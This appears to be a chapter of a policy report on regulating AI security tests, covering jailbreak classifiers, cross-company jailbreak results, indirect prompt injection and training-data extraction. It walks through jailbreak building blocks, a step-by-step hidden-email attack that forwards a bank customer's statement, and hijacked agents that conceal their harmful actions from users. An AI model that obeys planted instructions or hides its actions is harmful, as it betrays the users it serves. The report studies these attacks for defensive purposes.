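Anthropic has published more than most developers about this trade-off. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of both. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise them as jailbreaks, and then train classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier screened the user's input and another scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer mid-sentence.

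Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

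Anthropic had also offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Quoting the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points together as one product's results would be misleading, because they come from different systems.

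The contest also exposed a software error that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. It let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues traced one participant's apparent universal jailbreak to this error.

Anthropic's system did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and that it didn't repair the classifiers during the week as weaknesses appeared. Both points are fair, and they show how much the result of a jailbreak test depends on its rules.

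Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the separate input check with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question and so has a better chance of recognising a disguised answer. The new system was harder to break but cost 50 per cent more to run than the old one. To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper check in front of the classifier. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide what to block.

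| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary use | Added computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

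A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. No participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight in about 1,700 hours of attempts. The saving in computation is large, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1 per cent.

The other improvements are less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the version with two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attack queries would have turned up fewer than two serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one is weak evidence that it is more robust. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the fall is about a third when measured against the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues found for a different version of the older design. Experts working outside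 the contest fully broke the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort, although no contest participant did.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is one exchange in 2,000, which the bank's clerks would hardly notice. A laboratory could see many more refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A regulator should therefore ask for false refusal rates among people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subject.

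### Comparing four companies

Anthropic designed these tests for its own products. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same attacks against several companies' models in June and July 2026, and Timm and colleagues describe the results.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional technical manual with a missing chapter. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by adding a persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages fixed in advance. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

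They used these combinations to try to get answers to 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals. There were 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state an obviously harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions with no stated purpose, which they chose because it would be hard to justify needing the information for ordinary work.

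Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They then tested these on 24 new requests and applied the same threshold. Finally, they ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them.

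An automated grader scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted it as a successful jailbreak only if it passed on all three. When the researchers compared the grader with human judgements on 600 examples, it wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of harmless or useless answers as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the published number.

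| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Experience made a large difference to the number of successes, but random search and the expert did well in largely the same domains, which suggests that cheap random testing can find a model's weak areas.

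Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 sometimes answered requests it should have refused. When the researchers made each of the 360 requests plainly ten times, it gave a usable answer at least once for 15 of them. But random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including Grok. This is some evidence that companies with weak safeguards elsewhere have worked on the danger that worries governments most.

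The dollar figures are more reliable for ranking the models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The ranking stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, but the dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost for Grok's weakest domain, while the lowest figure for Grok in the study's own table of costs by domain is $102. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of the same kind of search, so an attacker with a better method could spend less.

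Timm and colleagues didn't measure how often harmless requests were refused, which is a more serious gap. Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 requests before the model produced any answer, even with no jailbreak attached. This was right for these requests, but a model that refused every chemistry question would have scored just as well.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same building blocks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of them can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. The researchers argue that any large developer can meet the standard, because competitors already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. They add that a model that meets it may still be insecure.

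The main reason is that the standard covers only static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance. It omits adaptive attacks, in which a person or program studies the model's answers and revises the prompt until it works. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. They plan to add adaptive attacks later. Until then, a developer could pass by defending against 67 known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

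### How long experts need

The red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses adaptive attacks and measures how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. The time rose from ten minutes to seven hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, who heads the red team. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

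Davies also found that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that publishes one figure for "jailbreak resistance" could be reporting either result. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to the work companies put into safeguards. This weakens any argument that a regulator can wait for more capable models to solve the problem.

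In the most recent timing, from May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The models may come from different companies and the subjects may differ, so the drop from the earlier seven-hour result doesn't show that safeguards had become slightly worse.

AISI's testers have also had advantages that a criminal would lack, so an outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI says that for their work on its biological safeguards, it gave them access to unreleased prototypes, models with some safeguards removed and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences and enforcement during tests so that the team could examine each part separately. But a stranger may need only seconds to copy a method that took experts six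 hours to find, and automation can reduce the experts' work too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5 per cent. OpenAI describes that gain as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so classifiers may catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse.

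These results are compatible, because only adaptive testing gives an idea of how much work a skilled attacker would need to bypass a model's safeguards.

### A duty limited to severe harms

A legal duty to test for jailbreaks is easiest to justify where the harm would be catastrophic. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons plainly meet the condition of material harm, and cyberattacks increasingly do. Developers of hosted models also control how well their models resist jailbreaks, since they train the refusals, run the classifiers and manage the accounts. Open-weight developers have much less control after release.

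Others can repeat such tests without making the attacks public. FAR.AI removed the dangerous details from its published study and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. A regulator could do the same with its own test set.

It is harder to judge whether a proportionate defence exists. If Anthropic's figures hold for other companies, strong classifiers add about 1 per cent to computing costs and block one exchange in 2,000, a small burden compared with the benefit of making a biological weapon harder to build. The burden is likely to be greater for cyberattacks, because defenders routinely ask the same questions as attackers. Giving security professionals more access would reduce it, but developers would have to verify who they are.

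Defining success is the hardest part of testing for jailbreaks. FAR.AI's human graders agreed well with each other on whether an answer amounted to real help. Its outside experts agreed less on whether some of the requests about chemistry and explosives were harmful, since industry uses many of the same materials and procedures. The researchers respond that the models classified nearly all of these requests as harmful, but those classifications reflect how developers trained the models and don't settle the experts' disagreement. The 75 per cent bar is a better response, because a few doubtful requests are unlikely to change whether a result meets it.

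This disagreement arose in a field where almost everyone accepts that some knowledge is too dangerous to hand out. In other fields, people disagree even about that principle. The same remark can be an insult in one country and political satire in another, and frank advice about drug doses could endanger one user and save another. A general duty to prevent "harmful" answers would make the regulator decide these questions for everyone and give developers reason to make their models refuse anything doubtful. Developers can still test for such content against their own policies, and the law can hold them to what they claim.

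For severe harms, a regulator could reasonably require developers to run a shared set of static attacks, to have independent experts attack the model adaptively, and to report how long the experts needed and what access they had. It should also require developers to test the same safeguards on harmless questions from chemists, doctors and security staff, because otherwise the easiest way to do well is to refuse those questions too.

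## Hijacking: instructions hidden in what a model reads

In a hijacking, a third party plants instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the model reads them while working for the user and carries them out. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Security researchers call planting the instructions indirect prompt injection, and hijacking is the result when it works.

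Some defences against jailbreaks help less against hijacking. A developer can ban someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but the account involved in a hijacking belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one. Content filters also help less, because a filter that checks only the action can't distinguish a legitimate request from a hijacking. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but forwarding a customer's statement is routine if the clerk requested it and a data breach if a stranger did.

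Hijacking raises fewer disputes about what users should be allowed to do, because hardly any users want an assistant that follows instructions from strangers.

A legal duty to test for hidden instructions would have to specify "indirect" prompt injection, because people also use "prompt injection" for attacks that the user types. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests in which the attacker talks to the model directly, mostly using jailbreak techniques such as adopting personas and rewording refused requests. A model can also perform very differently against the two kinds of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks in OpenAI's own tests and on 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. If a rule required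 only a "prompt injection rate", a developer could report only the first figure.

### One attack, step by step

An attack on the bank's email assistant could go like this:

1. The attacker learns or guesses that the bank uses an assistant that can search a mailbox and forward messages.
2. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking email, perhaps a question about an invoice, and adds a passage meant for the assistant. The passage tells it to find a certain customer's statement and send it to an outside address. White or tiny type can hide the passage from human readers.
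3. The email arrives, and nothing happens until a clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
4. The assistant's software joins the bank's instructions, the clerk's request and the emails into one text for the model.
5. The model continues that text. If the injection works, its output includes a command to find the statement and another to forward it.
6. The software carries out both commands, because the assistant has permission to search and forward on the clerk's behalf.
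7. The clerk gets a normal-looking summary that mentions neither the planted passage nor the forwarded statement.

The attacker has not broken into a server or stolen a password. The bank's mail log records the forwarded message, but someone would have to look for it.

Some hijackings leave even less evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fake marketing email sent to someone whose assistant checks for urgent messages. Text hidden in the email makes the assistant mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, but no data goes to an outsider, and the assistant routinely marks emails as read.

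### Why there is no clean fix

Language models lack the enforced boundary between commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against comparing this weakness to SQL injection. He prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using privileges they themselves lack. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because any text they read may influence what they do.

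If he is right, an organisation can only make hijacking less likely and limit the damage. Marking outside content as data makes injections harder. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Limits enforced by the surrounding software give stronger protection. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

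He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare. He fears that companies will again build generative AI into most of their software before thinking about prompt injection, and that this time there will be no complete fix to adopt afterwards.

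### What training can do

The main defence inside the model is to train it to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules usually come first, then the system prompt, then the user's request. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, comes last and should have no authority of its own. Developers train the model on examples in which a planted instruction conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for following the request.

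OpenAI generates such examples automatically using GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained by having it practise against defending models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers, and training against its attacks substantially reduced successful injections on GPT-5.6.

Such training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction but doesn't create the missing boundary. The model still has to recognise where a passage came from, and attackers can imitate the style of a more trusted source. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, the most successful family of attacks imitated the model's own reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that models identify a speaker more by style than by label.

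Ranking is also harder to apply when a user delegates. If the clerk tells the assistant to do whatever the branch manager's email asks, the instructions in that email have the clerk's authority. If the manager has pasted a stranger's message into the email, the assistant has to work out how to treat that message.

Ranking also doesn't protect against lies. An email that falsely announces a supplier's new account number contains no instruction that the model could reject. An assistant that updates the payment details has followed its orders but relied on false information, as human clerks sometimes do. A test of resistance to injection doesn't measure vulnerability to this kind of fraud.

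### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early demonstration of how much the choice of attacks matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent is working on a legitimate task when it encounters data containing instructions to perform a second, malicious task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. According to the overview of UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, the framework also measures whether agents can still do useful work. This matters because an agent that ignored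 every email would be hard to hijack but useless as an email assistant.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target's workplace.

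The model is now long out of date, but the gap between the two figures is still a reason for caution. A developer could truthfully have published the 11 per cent figure alone, and a buyer would have learned only how well the model resisted attacks that the developer may already have known about.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious script often succeeded and had serious consequences. Stealing data succeeded less often but could do far more damage than the harmless email. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent.

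### A public competition

Most of the current evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models and runs public competitions to attack them. Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios of three kinds. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, health care or finance. In 15, it worked in a software project where it could run commands and change code. In the other 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The organisers fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action that would count as success, so participants wrote only the planted text.

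An attack normally succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid that action from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. A few scenarios used only one of these checks.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13 of them. Successful attacks continued at a fairly steady rate, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

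These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they leave out most of the harmful actions that the user could have noticed. If a bank's assistant forwards a statement and then admits it, the statement has still been leaked. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, almost twice its published rate.

In other respects, the test was harsher than real life. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, though reasoning may help them resist. In a later test, the attacks worked on Kimi K2 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without. But attackers couldn't send a second message after seeing the agent's reply, so the competition didn't measure attacks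 that build up over several exchanges.

The rates also include many weak attempts by inexperienced people. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different Gray Swan test, limited to strong attacks. In that test, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, about nine times the model's rate in the competition. With 100 attempts, the figure reached 63 per cent.

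### Attacks that work on many models

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Regulators can therefore learn little about strong models from attacks developed against weak ones, and a test set needs fresh attacks from people who have broken the best models available.

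One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. A single text that can hijack agents from several developers is also much closer to a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act than one hijacked assistant at one bank.

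CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such competitions as valuable because people keep finding new attacks on models that resist the known ones. The competitions also depend on a few talented participants. One person made all 63 successful uses of the simulation template, and several models might have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

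### Who paid for the evidence

AISI and several AI developers sponsored the competition, which had $40,000 in prizes. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the study. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's models. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and used a program to check most of the harmful actions, which makes favouritism difficult. However, the sponsors helped to choose the scenarios, and a company may do better on situations it has already thought about.

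Access to the results is a more lasting advantage. Gray Swan gave the developers involved the full set of attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. AISI and CAISI received everything, while the public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Restricting access is a sensible way to keep working attacks from criminals, but it gives the developers involved more attacks to train their models on than other developers have.

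Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the partners now include Google DeepMind, and developers including Reflection are sponsoring a three-week contest to attack agents in the software customers use.

### The benchmark of December 2026

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and take attacks from its competitions. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

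The news site iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the injection benchmark, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), from Schneier on Security, quotes results that Anthropic published in July from a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI built the benchmark together, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored close to perfect.

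| Model | Date of results | Attacker succeeds within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

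The July and December figures aren't directly comparable. Gray Swan's list of changes for 2 December refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the scenarios or attacks have probably changed. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than Argon.

The low scores may also understate the risk. People wrote the attacks during earlier competitions, so a benchmark that replays them is a static test of any model released since. Argon's 2.3 per cent is therefore closer in kind to the 11 per cent CAISI measured with existing attacks than to the 81 per cent it measured with attacks written specially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't show that Argon would do as badly against attacks written specially for it, but the benchmark can't rule that out. Nemotron's score is easier to interpret, because an attacker doesn't need new attacks if stored ones almost always succeed within 15 tries.

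The same caution applies to developers' own results. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5 on the July benchmark, at 20.0 per cent compared with 20.8, although OpenAI reports large gains from training against GPT-Red. Anthropic, a competitor, published the comparison, and OpenAI updated its own figures in August, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Or Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks written by people. Anthropic's most impressive figure also comes from its own testing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

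iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But the company also sells automated red-teaming, runs competitions that developers sponsor, and worked with Nvidia on 12 of the benchmarks. That partnership evidently didn't buy Nvidia a good result for Nemotron. A regulator that relied on the tracker should still want an institute without customers among the developers to repeat some of the tests.

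### What a developer could have to test

Success is easier to define for hijacking than for jailbreaks, because the tester can name the unauthorised action in advance and have a program check whether it happened. The program should check the outcome as well as the expected command. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* points out that grading only an agent's next action misses harm that comes several steps later or through another tool. For the bank, the test should record a failure if the statement reaches an outsider by any route. Testers should report separately how often the agent hid the action.

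The developer's control is harder to establish, because the result depends on the tools and permissions that the test supplies. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 4.8 per cent of attempts on agents with ordinary tools and in 2.5 per cent on coding agents. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded almost twice as often when it was operating a computer as when it was using ordinary tools. A regulator would therefore need at least one reference assistant with fixed permissions for each common type of agent, and should ask for results by agent type and by harmful action instead of a single average.

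Within such a fixed setting, though, developers have a lot of influence over how well a model resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found no significant link between a model's resistance and its general capability. Resistance seemed to depend more on who had trained the model. Google's progress is further evidence of developers' influence. When the researchers replayed the competition's attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

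Outsiders can repeat these tests if they have the attacks. AISI and CAISI hold the full set from the competition, so government testers could do this now without making the attacks public. They would have to run each attack many times, because some attacks that had broken a model failed when the researchers tried them on it again.

A reasonable duty to test would focus on harms that are serious and hard to undo, such as sending out private data, destroying files, moving money or running an attacker's program. It could leave out attacks that only make an agent send a harmless email. It would also have to count how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, or developers could improve their scores by making agents ignore anything that looks like a request.

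When a regulator judges whether a defence is proportionate, a developer whose model fails 94 per cent of the time can't plausibly argue that nothing better is possible if competitors' models fail less than 3 per cent of the time on the same benchmark. It could argue that it lacks their money or attack data, and the regulator could partly address this by sharing attack data with smaller developers.

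Voluntary reporting has been uneven. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by spring 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent and OpenAI for one, using known attacks. Meta offered a test based on AgentDojo, and Google had published nothing on injection for its Gemini 3 models. A bank choosing between them couldn't have compared them fairly from the companies' own documents.

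### Whether to test only agents

Requiring hijacking tests only for models intended for use as agents would exempt developers whose models can do little harm when hijacked. If a model only translates text for a person to read, a successful injection produces a bad translation. Testing that model as if it could move money would produce an alarming figure that doesn't apply to its intended use.

Deciding which models the duty should cover is difficult because an integrator can connect almost any capable language model to tools, whatever the developer intended. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out. If the duty depended only on how developers described their models, some would avoid it by not calling them agents. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, as saying that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves need to know that it behaves reasonably by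 default.

Hijacking can do harm even when the model has no tools. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and an applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application. The model only produces a score, but the applicant may get an interview in place of someone else.

A better rule would base the duty on what the developer has built and offers. Developers that train a model to use tools, or supply instructions for connecting it to them, should have to run the full set of agent tests before release. Developers of other general-purpose models would only need to run a short test of whether planted text changes a summary or a score, and state clearly that they haven't tested the model as an agent. The bank could then choose another model for its mailbox or pay for the missing tests itself.

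## Extraction of training data and other confidential information

A hijacked assistant can send out data that it can read at the time, but a model can also reveal text it learned in training. That text may have nothing to do with the system the model now runs in. If the developer's training data included a web page with someone's home address, a bank's email assistant might output that address even though the bank never held it.

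Testers use "data extraction" or "leakage" for at least four problems:

- A user gets the model to reproduce passages of its training data word for word.
- Someone who already has a record works out whether it was in the training data (membership inference).
- A user gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt.
- One person receives another person's data from the current conversation, or from the memory that some assistants keep between conversations.

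Reproduction of training passages and membership inference depend mainly on the model, because the information is in its weights. A bank that uses the model in an assistant can filter what the assistant writes, but it can't remove a memorized address from the model. Leaks of system prompts and other people's data come from the bank's software, which puts them into the text that the model reads. If one clerk's assistant quotes a file that only another clerk may see, the software gave the model that file, and a programmer can find the fault, as with other leaks caused by tools and permissions. The bank can test for this by adding an invented customer to one clerk's files and asking about that customer from another clerk's account.

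"Model extraction" is different again. It means copying a model's abilities by querying it, which is a form of theft.

### Memorisation and how to measure it

Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, but the model also stores the wording of some passages. Nobody fully understands why it stores those and not others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower and requires the passage to appear in the model's output. A model can therefore have memorised text that no known prompt produces, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't show that the text is absent.

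In the standard test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks once whether it continues with exactly the other 50. But most products choose each token partly at random, so one attempt isn't enough. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with two numbers, *n* and *p*. A passage is extractable if a user who sends the prompt *n* times has a probability *p* of getting the exact text at least once.

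The calculation starts with a single attempt. The chance of getting the whole passage, *q*, is the chance of the first correct token, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Suppose that the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90 per cent. Then *q* is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so one attempt in 200 succeeds. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

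1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The chance of at least one success is about 5 per cent in 10 attempts, 40 per cent in 100 and more than 99 per cent in 1,000. If the model gave each token a probability of 99 per cent instead of 90, a single attempt would succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to make 1,000 attempts. They can run the passage through the model once to get the probability of each token, then apply the formula. A customer who receives only text can't use this method.

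Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *q* is at least 0.1 per cent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. A 50-token passage reaches that level only if the model gives the correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average, which almost never happens with text it hasn't memorised. The researchers chose this level as scientific evidence of memorisation, and accept that the law might set a different one, because text that takes thousands of prompts to recover may pose little practical risk. But they also mention later work in which a single attempt, without random token selection, often produced passages near the 0.1 per cent level almost word for word. The figure therefore depends on how the attacker can make the model generate text.

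### From fragments to whole books

Researchers have extracted training data from language models since at least 2021, when Carlini and colleagues published an early study of the method. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT 3.5 to produce training text with repetitive prompts unrelated to that text. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the outputs with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, less than two pages of a book.

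Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training. They went through each book, starting a new passage every ten characters, and calculated the chance of extracting each one. *The Great Gatsby* alone yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages. Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model, had a 35.2 per cent chance of producing one quotation from the novel, so an attacker would need fewer than three attempts on average to extract it.

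Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy. An average over 200 books would hide this result, and an average over millions of personal records could hide the few that a model can reproduce. Regulators should therefore ask for worst-case results as well as the average.

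Products that companies host are harder targets because they refuse some requests and filter some answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused, it reached the end or they had used up the allotted number of requests. To exclude chance resemblances, they counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

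| Model | Versions of the request tried before it complied | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

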